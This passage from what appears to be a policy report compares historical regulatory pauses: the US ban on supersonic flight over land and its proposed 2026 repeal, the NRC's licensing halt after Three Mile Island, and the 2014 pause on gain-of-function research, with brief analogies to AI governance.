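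| Period | Average boom | More than a little annoyed | Felt like complaining | Could live with eight booms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 11 weeks | 1.13 psf | 37% | 16% | Over 90% |
| Next 8 weeks | 1.23 psf | 44% | 23% | 81% |
| Last 7 weeks | 1.60 psf | 56% | 22% | 73% |

By the end, about a quarter of residents said they could not live with the booms. The FAA took the other three-quarters as vindication, while opponents cited the rise in annoyance over time. But the booms also grew stronger during those weeks, so the figures cannot separate the effect of louder booms from that of weariness. Borsky thought loudness was the main cause.

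The trial was milder than a real service would have been. No aircraft flew at night, and even in the last phase the average boom was weaker than Concorde's, which was about 2 psf. The city was also well disposed towards aviation. Almost a third of residents had a personal or family connection with the industry, and more than three-quarters recognised how much it mattered locally. People with such connections reacted much like their neighbours, but beliefs about aviation and the booms made a large difference. Among people who thought that the SST was essential to the country, that local booms were unavoidable and that booms did no damage, 92 per cent could still accept the booms at the end, compared with 57 per cent of those with the opposite views.

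Engineers found no significant damage to the houses they had fitted with instruments, but over 40 per cent of residents believed that booms had damaged their own. The FAA received more than 12,000 calls and more than 5,000 damage claims, Popular Science reports, and the city council asked the agency to stop the flights. Those numbers probably understate the discontent, because fewer than one in 20 residents called and 70 per cent did not know where to complain. Anger over the handling of damage claims eventually turned Mike Monroney, an Oklahoma senator and one of aviation's strongest allies in Congress, against the SST.

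Noise can be unacceptable even when most people can tolerate it. Every supersonic flight over land would have exposed everyone along its route to a sonic boom to save a few hundred passengers a couple of hours, and most of the people underneath would never have bought a ticket.

### Two decisions, in 1971 and 1973

Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom with a few friends in March 1967. Environmental groups joined the campaign, as did economists who doubted the aircraft would ever pay for itself. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to end funding for the aircraft, the Senate by 51 to 46. The House tried to revive the programme in May, but by then Boeing had warned that a restart would cost hundreds of millions of dollars more, and the Senate refused.

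Congress stopped funding Boeing's aircraft but did not forbid the company to build it, and Boeing would not go on with its own money. The vote therefore worked like a funding pause that nobody lifted, and it had no effect on Concorde or the Tu-144.

The 1973 rule bars civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1, the speed of sound, over the United States without special authorisation, regardless of who built or flies them. Military aircraft are exempt. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), which proposes repealing the rule, recounts the original reasoning. The FAA wanted to protect people from sonic booms and had no objection to speed itself. But researchers could not identify a level of boom that people would tolerate, and the agency had no dependable way to monitor booms or control their strength, whereas a speed limit was easy to enforce. The limit would also apply to a quiet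 supersonic aircraft, if anyone built one. One purpose of the special authorisations was to let a manufacturer show in a test area that its aircraft could fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

People on the coast still heard booms from aircraft out at sea. In 1978 the FAA extended the rule to prohibit flights to or from American airports, which in practice meant Concorde flights, from causing booms that reach the shore, even when the aircraft is outside the country.

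### Concorde's landing rights

Concorde also needed airports that would accept it, and its engines were very loud at take-off. In February 1976 William Coleman, the transportation secretary, allowed British Airways and Air France a 16-month trial of limited services to Washington and New York. Flights to Dulles airport, near Washington, could begin that May because the federal government ran the airport.

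Concorde's most important commercial route was to New York, where a local body, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, operated Kennedy airport. The Port Authority barred Concorde in March 1976 while it studied the noise, and the airlines sued. The federal appeals court accepted that an airport operator could set reasonable, nondiscriminatory noise limits, but found that the Port Authority had taken too long to set any. The Supreme Court declined to keep the ban in place, and services to New York began in November 1977. Residents near Kennedy had delayed the aircraft for about 20 months without any finding that it broke a noise limit.

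In 1978 the federal government required supersonic aircraft to meet noise limits for take-off and landing but exempted Concordes flown before 1980, according to the FAA. The exemption covered the small fleet already built, and any later generation had to be quieter.

### Noise, ozone or money

Noise best explains the 1973 rule. The FAA gave it as the reason, and the ban applies only over land, where people would hear a boom. Atmospheric scientists had begun to warn that exhaust at high altitude could erode the ozone layer, which gave members of Congress another reason to vote against the SST in 1971. But concern about ozone cannot explain why the ban applies only over land, since an aircraft does the same damage to the ozone layer wherever it flies. The best-known scientific case, by the chemist Harold Johnston, also appeared only in August 1971, after Congress had voted.

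Money mattered more than noise in 1971. When the subsidy ended, Boeing did not look for other investors, as a company expecting large profits could have done. But the noise also affected the cost of each aircraft, because a ban on supersonic flight over land would reduce sales and leave fewer aircraft to cover the cost of design. Suppose, for illustration, that designing an aircraft costs $4 billion. If airlines buy 500, the price of each must include $8 million for design. If a ban cuts sales to 200, the price of each must include $20 million, and the higher price puts off still more buyers. Airlines could see a ban coming because the FAA had proposed one in 1970.

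Few airlines wanted Concorde even for North Atlantic routes, which the ban hardly affected. This suggests that supersonic travel would have been a poor business even without the ban. Pan Am and TWA, the leading American carriers across the Atlantic, gave up their options in January 1973, about two months before the FAA issued the final rule. Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned, bought the aircraft, and just 14 entered airline service. Concorde burned about as much fuel across the Atlantic as a Boeing 747 while carrying roughly a quarter of the passengers, and oil prices rose steeply from late 1973. British and French taxpayers paid more than £1 billion for its development, several times the original estimate.

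The Soviet Union had no such ban. The Tu-144 carried passengers over land between Moscow and Alma-Ata, but only from November 1977 to June 1978. The service's short life is weaker evidence, because the aircraft was unreliable and one crashed on a test flight just before the service ended.

Poor economics would probably have kept supersonic fleets small even without the American rule. The rule still closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles, where some travellers would have paid for speed, and it reduced the reward for designing a quieter aircraft. The value lost is unknown. Weak demand also helps explain why the ban lasted, because for decades few companies had an aircraft they wanted to fly over land. The FAA asked for information on future supersonic designs in 1986 and proposed take-off and landing limits for them in 1990, then withdrew the proposal in 1994 and called for more research.

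### The charge of protectionism

Concorde's supporters in Britain and France suspected that the United States, having failed to build a supersonic airliner, was shutting out theirs. The timing looked bad because by 1973, when the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land, no American manufacturer stood to lose sales.

Yet the American industry had no supersonic aircraft to protect, and the FAA had proposed the ban while Boeing was still working on one. Federal officials let Concorde fly to Washington and New York, and later exempted it from noise limits that other supersonic aircraft had to meet. Several European countries also restricted sonic booms over their land. The American ban stayed in force even when it held back American companies.

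The charge is more plausible if the ban was meant to protect ordinary jets, because Concorde competed with the Boeing 747 for first-class passengers and American manufacturers stood to gain. But a government intent on protecting them would hardly have opened the North Atlantic, Concorde's best market. The lack of an American SST better explains why the ban met so little resistance at home. No American manufacturer had a finished supersonic aircraft to defend, and no American airline had bought one.

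### Repealing the rule

American start-ups revived interest in supersonic airliners in the 2010s, and in 2018 Congress told the FAA to take the lead in writing standards for them. In February 2025 one of these companies, Boom Supersonic, flew its XB-1 test aircraft faster than sound under a special authorisation without sending an audible boom to the ground. The flight used a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising height, so a shock wave heading down bends back up. If the aircraft flies only a little faster than sound, the wave turns before it reaches the ground. The technique depends on the weather along the route and would not work at Concorde's cruising speed of Mach 2.

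In his executive order of 6 June 2025, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, President Trump directed the FAA to repeal the ban. The deadline was 3 December 2025, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The agency missed it and signed a proposal on 30 June 2026. The ban stayed in force while the public commented on the proposal until 17 August.

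The proposal would replace the speed limit with a noise limit. An aircraft could exceed Mach 1 over land if its boom at the surface did not exceed 0.11 psf, about a fifteenth of the average in the last weeks of the Oklahoma City tests. The operator would first have to show the FAA, by measurement or modelling, that the aircraft could stay within the limit. It would then need no permission for individual flights. This would be closer to pre-market approval than to an outright ban.

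The FAA still doesn't know how loud a boom people will tolerate, the same gap that led it to ban all supersonic flight over land in 1973. It set the new limit, 0.11 psf, where measurements suggested that people would no longer hear a boom. NASA's X-59, an experimental aircraft shaped to turn the boom into a quieter thump, is meant to provide evidence on what people will tolerate through flights over communities. Until then, aircraft that rely on a softened boom must meet the same limit to fly supersonic over land. Popular Science objects that the agency is acting before those tests. The objection has limited force against a rule that keeps audible booms off the ground, but it would be a serious objection to a looser limit later.

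The FAA estimates that its proposal would save about $2.4 million in paperwork, but it does not estimate how much passengers have lost from half a century without supersonic travel over land. It does not expect a manufacturer to seek certification based on this rule alone, because standards for take-off and landing noise are still to come. It planned to propose those standards later in 2026, and the executive order calls for final ones by June 2027.

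In March 2026 the US House passed a bill requiring the FAA to allow supersonic flights that send no boom to the ground, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). The bill was awaiting Senate action in July, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026). If it becomes law, the FAA could not restore a blanket speed limit unless Congress changed the law.

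## Nuclear plant licensing after Three Mile Island

Unlike supersonic travel, which had barely begun when the FAA restricted it, nuclear power was an established industry in 1979. US utilities were running about 70 reactors and building dozens more. After the accident at Three Mile Island that year, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued no operating licences for 11 months and no full-power licences for almost 17. It needed no new law to do this, because utilities already had to obtain a construction permit before building a reactor and an operating licence before loading the fuel, and the commission could withhold either.

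### The accident of 28 March 1979

At about 4 a.m., the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The containment building held in most of the radioactive material, and people nearby received only small doses. But for several days nobody could say whether the danger was over. Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people fled the area.

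### What the commission stopped

The NRC dealt first with reactors of the same design as those at Three Mile Island. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied both units there and seven other reactors then in service. The owners of those seven agreed to shut them down or keep them shut, and the commission confirmed this in orders issued in May 1979. Before restarting, the owners had to make the backup water supply more reliable, rewrite procedures and retrain operators. All seven had permission to run again by July.

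Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, which had the same design as Unit 2, was out of service for refuelling on the day of the accident. It was undamaged but stayed closed until 1985. In June 1979 Thornburgh told the NRC that he opposed a restart until the commission had settled "a number of very serious issues", according to *Incident Chronology at TMI from NRC*, compiled by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. On 2 July the commission ordered the reactor to stay shut until it had assurances of safe operation, and in August it set up a board to hold hearings.

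Those hearings increasingly concerned the company's honesty. Some operators had cheated on their licensing exams, and in 1984 the company that had run the plant pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over leak tests at Unit 2 before the accident. Corroded steam generator tubes caused further delay. Residents also argued that the NRC had to consider the psychological harm of a restart, but the Supreme Court rejected this in 1983. In May 1985 the commissioners voted to allow the restart, and the reactor started up that October. Owners of other reactors of the same design had satisfied the NRC within weeks, largely because they only had to fix equipment and training, while the owner of Unit 1 also had to show that officials could trust it.

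Meanwhile, the commission had stopped issuing licences for new plants, at first informally while its staff worked on the accident. In October 1979 the commissioners announced that they would decide on any new permit or licence themselves. On 2 November they voted 4–0 to suspend the immediate-effectiveness rule (Chilk 1979, *Affirmation Session 79-36*), which had allowed a licence to take effect soon after a hearing board ruled in the utility's favour, even if opponents appealed. According to a later NRC staff paper, an appeal board and the commissioners then had to review each favourable decision first and consider whether to delay it. Congress had made a similar change for new drugs in 1962, when it ended approval by default.

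In November 1978, with 86 plants under construction, the NRC expected to issue 14 operating licences in fiscal years 1979 and 1980. By August 1979 it had cut that forecast to eight. Only two reactors received full-power licences between the accident and the end of fiscal 1980.

The pause ended in stages. The NRC's *ACRS 1979 Letter Reports* lists letters that the commission's safety advisers sent it on the same day in December 1979 about the pause and about running the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee at low power. On 29 February 1980 Sequoyah's first reactor received a licence to load fuel and run at up to 5 per cent of full power. At that level a reactor produces far less heat and builds up less radioactive material, so an accident would be less dangerous, and operators can use the time to train. North Anna 2 in Virginia received the first full-power licence in August, followed by Sequoyah in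 September.

In 1976, after court decisions faulted its treatment of nuclear waste, the NRC had also stopped issuing full-power licences and construction permits but still let two utilities load fuel and test their reactors at up to 1 per cent of power.

Some people wanted a much wider halt. The day after the accident, Lochstet (1979) petitioned the NRC to suspend or revoke existing operating licences immediately. Federal rules required a reactor's emergency cooling to protect the fuel even if the largest pipe broke. A less severe fault had melted fuel at Three Mile Island, so Lochstet concluded that the calculations behind the licences were invalid. The emergency pumps had worked until the operators reduced their flow, which weakens his case against the equipment. But the calculations had not allowed for such a mistake, and operators at other plants could have made it too.

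The NRC never ordered a general shutdown. That July, 67 reactors were in commercial operation, and closing them all would have removed about a ninth of the country's electricity during an oil crisis. Reactors waiting for a licence were easier to delay because nobody yet depended on their power.

### The terms for resuming

President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. In its October 1979 report, the commission put most of the blame on people and organisations. Training had not prepared the operators for a small leak, and more than 100 alarms had gone off in the first minutes. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had warned his colleagues that doing so could uncover a core, but the warning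 never reached Three Mile Island.

Kemeny's commission considered recommending a moratorium on new reactors, but no version won a majority. Instead, the commission recommended that the NRC review each application before granting a licence, decide which safety improvements the plant needed, check that the utility was competent to run it, and approve state and local emergency plans.

The NRC's staff gathered these and other recommendations into an Action Plan (NUREG-0660). According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert group that advises the commission, one main purpose of the December 1979 draft was to set criteria for ending the pause. A working group of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association, warned in AIF (1980) that a large number of less valuable items would dilute safety work already under way and delay licensing unnecessarily.

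The NRC published the final plan in May 1980. That November it issued NUREG-0737, which listed the requirements it had approved for reactors and their deadlines. Utilities had to install instruments that showed whether a relief valve was actually open, place an adviser with engineering training on every shift, build emergency response centres and rewrite their accident procedures. The industry's complaint about the draft had some merit. *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* shows that the NRC later combined closely related items so that it could rank them by priority, which would have been more useful at the start.

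The plan contained 176 items, some for utilities and others for the NRC. More than six years after the accident, an audit by GAO (1985) found that Congress still needed a full account of progress. It recommended that the NRC report on every item, which the agency did in January 1987. In its ten-year review of the Kemeny recommendations, the NRC was still reporting on unfinished work. The commission had therefore resumed licensing long before it and the utilities completed the reforms. New plants had to meet the requirements to get a licence, while plants already in service had years to comply.

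After the accident, the NRC required emergency plans covering a zone of about ten miles around each plant. These plans normally depended on local officials, which created another point at which a plant could be stopped. On Long Island, Suffolk County decided that people could not evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham reactor. The utility finished the plant at a cost of more than $5 billion but never ran it commercially. In 1989 the utility agreed to close the plant, and electricity customers paid much of the cost.

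### The earlier halt over Calvert Cliffs

Reactor licensing had already stopped for about as long in the early 1970s, without an accident. In July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, had failed to carry out the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. According to Resources for the Future, the AEC had examined only radiation hazards and ignored effects such as the warm water that plants discharge. The case concerned the Calvert Cliffs plant on Chesapeake Bay, but the ruling covered every unfinished reactor. The AEC did not appeal.

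At the beginning of 1972 the AEC had a backlog of 65 applications for 97 reactors, and it had issued no construction permit or full-power licence for about a year. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5* (Davis 2019) attributes a 17-month halt ending in May 1972 to the court ruling. The ruling cannot be the whole explanation, because a 17-month halt would have begun about half a year before it. The AEC was already struggling with a growing number of applications, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3*. It had also found flaws in the standard emergency cooling system. Time's *Delaying Nuclear Power* named both the flaws and the ruling as causes of delay at 93 reactors.

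The AEC ended the halt by carrying out the reviews the court required. It added staff and reorganised its licensing divisions. The AEC and engineering firms had expected the environmental work to add two years to each project, but the agency cut the average review for a construction permit to less than ten months.

After the earlier licensing halt, utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, more than in any other year, so a halt alone was not enough to end demand. The 1979 halt lasted about as long, but no orders followed it, so the lack of orders must have been due mainly to something other than the halt.

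### Why the orders stopped

*Three Mile Island* (2019) calls the accident the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation. But reactor orders had already collapsed before it. Utilities ordered 28 reactors in 1974 but only 13 over the next four years, and they eventually cancelled all 41. Hultman and Koomey found in a 2013 article that about 40 per cent of all American reactor cancellations came before the accident. In a letter, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed 12 planned reactors that utilities gave up from September 1979 onwards, and said it had received no new applications for construction permits since 1978.

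Utilities had expected demand to grow faster than it did. Until the early 1970s, Americans used about 7 per cent more electricity each year. At that rate, a utility that needed 10,000 megawatts of capacity would need almost 20,000 ten years later, which was about how long it took to plan and build a reactor. After the oil shock of 1973, growth slowed to between 2 and 3 per cent. At 2.5 per cent, the same utility would need only about 2,800 megawatts of new capacity over those ten years, instead of the almost 10,000 it would have planned.

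Borrowing also became much more expensive. The rate that American banks charged their best customers passed 20 per cent in 1980. A utility pays for a reactor years before it can sell any electricity, so high interest rates add the most to the cost of projects that take a long time to build. The table shows the final cost, in billions of dollars, of a plant that needs $1 billion of labour and materials. The figures are illustrative, calculated as if the builder spent the money at a steady rate and borrowed all of it.

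| Interest rate | Built in 6 years | Built in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| 12% | 1.43 | 2.13 |

Doubling the construction time adds $0.25 billion at the lower interest rate, and doubling the interest rate adds $0.23 billion with the shorter construction time. Doubling both adds $0.93 billion. Almost half of that increase comes from the combination of the delay and the high rate, so nobody can say exactly how much of the increase is due to regulators and how much to lenders.

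After Three Mile Island, U.S. utilities finished about 50 reactors that they had already started, and the number in operation rose to 112 in 1990. The 1990 total was still far below the 199 reactors that, according to Davis, were operable, under construction or under contract at the end of 1973. Watts Bar 1 in Tennessee entered service in 1996 and Watts Bar 2 in 2016. The NRC did not approve new construction again until 2012, when it licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

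### How much did regulation add to the cost?

The AEC listed many reasons for rising costs in its 1973 report on the industry, which Davis quotes. They included changing rules and slow licensing, as well as late deliveries, a shortage of skilled workers, falling productivity and inflation. Many of these problems also affected other power plants, but nuclear plants were exposed to them for longer because they took about seven and a half years to build, compared with six for plants that burned coal or oil.

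*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compared 349 reactors in seven countries by overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it could be built at once, without interest. Inflation-adjusted overnight costs almost tripled among American reactors that were started between 1967 and 1972 and completed before the 1979 accident. Many of the reactors still under construction then cost far more. In South Korea, which repeatedly built similar designs, costs fell. Lovering and her colleagues concluded that nuclear power does not inevitably become more expensive and that national policies and building practices matter a great deal.

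Koomey, Hultman and Grubler disputed these conclusions in a 2017 reply. They objected that overnight cost leaves out the interest that builds up during a delay, and that nobody had independently audited the Korean figures. The first objection is important because all four plants in the table above have the same overnight cost, although the most expensive one's total cost is over three-quarters higher than the cheapest one's. But leaving out interest does not explain why overnight costs rose so much faster in the United States than in some other countries.

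*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the cost of building American nuclear plants. Over half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as engineering services and supervising workers. The cost of a containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the rise. At recent plants, workers installed materials up to 13 times more slowly than the industry's estimates assumed.

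Regulation could still have caused some of the increase, because it can raise soft costs. If a rule changes after the concrete has set, engineers have to redraw the plans, crews have to tear out finished work, and supervisors have to document it all again. The accident led to many such changes at plants that were already half built. But costs were rising sharply before 1979, so the rules adopted after the accident cannot have started the increase, though earlier rules may have contributed. Regulation was probably a large cause, but no study has reliably separated its effect from those of poor management and slow construction.

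### Utilities inspecting one another

In December 1979, weeks after Kemeny's report urged the industry to set its own standards, utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company with a nuclear plant joined. INPO inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include engineers from other utilities. The teams watch the staff at work, grade the plant and give the company the results in confidence.

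INPO has no legal power to fine a utility or close a plant. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that utilities accepted it anyway because they realised the worst operator in the country could ruin all of them, since another serious accident might lead the public to demand the closure of every reactor. They had also seen the financial damage from Three Mile Island. GAO's *Greater Commitment Needed To Solve Continuing Problems at Three Mile Island* (1981) described the plant's parent company as close to insolvency, with a $600 million cleanup and no money set aside for it.

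Cooperation was easier because most utilities were local monopolies, so a utility that ran its plant recklessly could not take customers from one in another state. In the payoff table for firms A and B, this removes the $30 million that one firm takes from the other and leaves the shared danger of an accident. A utility could still save money by cutting corners, but did not have to do so to keep up with a rival. AI developers compete for the same customers, which complicates proposals for them to police themselves in a similar way.

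INPO also pressured chief executives. At a private annual meeting, its president told them how each company's plants had scored. Poor grades could raise a utility's insurance costs, and the NRC could step in if the industry failed to act.

The case of Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania showed how much INPO depended on the NRC. INPO's inspectors had criticised the plant for years, but the company had not fixed the problems. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that senior management was at fault, and the top executives left.

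American reactors became much more reliable under this system. They produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88 per cent in 2000. INPO probably contributed, but NRC rules, growing experience and competition in electricity markets also helped. Both INPO and the NRC missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had corroded almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

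### The health cost of building less

When a reactor is idle, another plant usually burns more fuel. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that air pollution from coal kills about 24.5 people in Europe for every terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with 2.8 for gas and fewer than 0.1 for nuclear power. A 1,000-megawatt reactor producing 60 per cent of its maximum output generates about 5.3 terawatt-hours a year. On these figures, replacing it with coal for a year would cause about 130 deaths, and replacing it with gas about 15.

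The NRC's forecast fell from 14 licences to eight, which suggests the pause may have delayed about six reactors. If it kept six such reactors idle for a year and coal replaced all their output, about 770 people died as a result. The number could be much lower, since some of those reactors were probably behind schedule anyway and other fuels would have filled part of the gap. Kemeny's commission expected the radiation released by the accident to cause so few cancers, if any, that nobody would ever detect them. But the pause was meant to prevent a worse accident, and it is impossible to know whether it did.

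More direct evidence comes from the Tennessee Valley, where the public utility shut down its Browns Ferry and Sequoyah reactors in 1985 because of safety problems. Severnini (2017) found that coal plants replaced almost all the lost power and that average birth weight fell by about 5 per cent where pollution rose most.

Worldwide estimates are far larger and less certain. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) calculated that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) estimated that Americans lost 141 million years of life because reactor building slowed after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. That figure is hard to accept, because American utilities had stopped ordering reactors eight years before Chernobyl. Any such estimate depends on how many reactors companies would otherwise have built, and weak demand and high interest rates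 would have limited that number under any regulator.

### Deadlines and new rules since 2025

Congress began to push the NRC towards faster licensing with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which reduced fees for developers of advanced reactors and told the agency to regulate without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power. President Trump went much further in May 2025 with an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The order requires the NRC to make a final decision on a new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an existing one within a year. It also requires the agency to revise its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026.

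Those revisions include the basis of the NRC's radiation limits, which is the assumption that any dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer, in proportion to the dose. The order directed the agency to reconsider that assumption, which critics say makes reactors more expensive for no measurable gain in health. Looser limits could reduce construction costs as well as paperwork, but they are harder to justify than quicker reviews because the effects of very small doses are too slight to measure reliably.

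Another order signed the same day directed the Department of Energy to authorise test reactors itself, bypassing the NRC, and set a target of starting up at least three by 4 July 2026. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners, which raised doubts about whether the NRC could still refuse a project the White House wanted.

The NRC has shown that it can work faster. In December 2025 its staff completed the safety review for a reactor that TerraPower, a company backed by Bill Gates, plans to build in Wyoming. The review took about 18 months instead of the planned 27.

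Quicker licensing will not by itself make reactors cheap. The two new reactors at Vogtle used a combined licence, which replaced the separate construction permit and operating licence. The NRC granted it less than four years after the application, but one reactor was not finished until 2023 and the other until 2024. The project cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

Deadlines work best when an agency has enough staff to meet them, as the FDA did once fees paid for more reviewers. Trump ordered the NRC to cut staff as part of a reorganisation, but allowed its licensing teams to grow. If the agency loses too many experienced engineers, it will have to miss deadlines or review applications less thoroughly.

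## The 2014 funding pause on gain-of-function research

In October 2014, the US government stopped funding some experiments that make viruses more dangerous. It halted them this way because no American agency had a general power over such experiments comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to stop a reactor by withholding its licence. The government expected the pause to last less than a year, but it lasted more than three.

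Gain-of-function research changes a microbe to give it a new ability or strengthen an existing one. Much of this work is harmless. The dispute concerns the small part that could make a potential pandemic virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists do this work to learn which changes to watch for in nature and to prepare vaccines and drugs. But an altered virus could infect a laboratory worker and spread, or someone could misuse the published results. As with some AI hazards, the harm can arise during development, so a rule about sales would come too late to prevent it.

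### From bird flu to the pause

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, produced forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets because flu affects them much as it affects people. H5N1 rarely passes from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, asked the journals publishing the work to leave out the details. It changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and both were published in full in 2012.

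Meanwhile, the flu researchers who wanted to do such work decided for themselves when to stop and when to resume. They announced a 60-day halt in January 2012 and extended it into what Akst, in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, calls a year-long moratorium. They ended it in January 2013, saying that governments had had time to write rules.

A series of blunders in federal laboratories triggered the government's own pause. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that dozens of its staff might have handled live anthrax that colleagues believed they had killed. In July a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. The CDC then disclosed that one of its laboratories had sent out a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. Nobody fell ill, and none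 of these incidents was a gain-of-function experiment. But the breaches raised doubts about safety at high-security national laboratories, according to *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (Steenhuysen, 2017).

### What the pause covered

On 17 October, the U.S. Government (2014) announced that agencies would release no new money for projects that they could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them, through the respiratory route. An agency head could grant an exception for research urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause did not cover computer modelling, work on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus, or routine monitoring of flu strains.

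The NIH initially identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause, according to the U.S. Government's list of questions and answers (2014). Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, later put the number of halted projects at 21. The agency eventually exempted ten, five on influenza and five on MERS, so about half of the projects stayed halted for the whole pause.

The pause was only partly mandatory. The government stopped contracted work but only asked scientists with existing grants to pause. Those scientists still had reason to comply because the NIH was also withholding continuation funding, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Privately funded laboratories received the same request, with no penalty for ignoring it. Kawaoka told NPR that he would start no new projects and would consult the NIH about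 those under way (Greenfieldboyce, 2014).

The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy on gain-of-function research. Virologists could do nothing to end it sooner, whereas the owners of reactors like the one at Three Mile Island had restarted them within weeks by making the changes the regulator wanted.

### How likely was a pandemic?

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, published the best-known estimate of the risk of a laboratory-caused pandemic in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They started with records from American high-containment laboratories, which had four staff infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent a year for each laboratory. Earlier studies suggested a 5 to 60 per cent chance that a worker infected with a readily transmissible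 flu virus would start a widespread outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance that one laboratory would cause a pandemic in a given year.

They then estimated that such a pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, depending mainly on how much of H5N1's deadliness the virus kept. The table multiplies the chances of a pandemic by the estimated deaths.

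| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | If it kills 2 million | If it kills 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 200 expected deaths | 140,000 expected deaths |
| 0.1% | 2,000 expected deaths | 1.4 million expected deaths |

Lipsitch and Inglesby's headline range of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year uses the higher probability. These figures are averages. In almost every year there would be no deaths, but the rare bad year would have enough to make the average large.

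Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that his laboratory should not be judged by the average American one. His laboratory had been built for this work, and his staff had protective equipment, flu vaccinations, antiviral drugs and a plan to isolate anyone exposed. After allowing for each precaution, he calculated that a virus would infect a worker and spread to others less than once in 33 billion years.

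Much of the gap comes from how the two sides treat safeguards. Suppose a laboratory has three safeguards, and each fails in one of every 100 accidents. If they fail independently, all three fail together in one of every million accidents. But if one accident in 1,000 involves a mistake that defeats all three, such as not knowing that a sample is dangerous, the risk is about a thousand times higher. The CDC's accidents in 2014 involved this kind of mistake. Staff took fewer precautions because they thought the anthrax was dead and the flu was mild.

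The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the virus would be to people. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that it would spread like a pandemic flu and, for their highest death toll estimate, that it would stay as lethal as H5N1. Nobody could test either assumption on people, but Fouchier pointed out that ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died from it.

Fouchier was right that a specialised laboratory should be safer than average, and the upper figure of 1.4 million deaths combines several pessimistic assumptions. But his own estimate is an interval more than twice the age of the universe, and no record of laboratory work is long enough to support it. Many scientists also believe that the H1N1 flu that spread around the world in 1977 came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because it closely matched a strain from the 1950s. Even if Lipsitch and Inglesby's range were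 a thousand times too high, the expected toll would still be between 2 and 1,400 deaths per laboratory each year, which few other workplaces could justify.

### The official study and the advice

The NIH paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific about $1 million for an independent analysis of risks and benefits. The final report, published in 2016 and more than 1,000 pages long, mostly compared altered viruses with their natural relatives. It found that many alterations added little to the risk of working with the original virus. The main exceptions were changes that helped a virus spread or evade existing immunity. Gryphon warned that too little was known about how often laboratory workers make mistakes to make firm estimates of absolute risk. The study therefore narrowed the list of worrying experiments but did not settle the argument between Lipsitch and Fouchier.

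The NSABB drew on that work in its May 2016 recommendations. It advised extra review before funding for the small class of experiments likely to produce a virus that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent. It said some experiments should not go ahead at all because their benefits could not justify the risk. It also urged the government to consider ways of overseeing such research regardless of who funded it.

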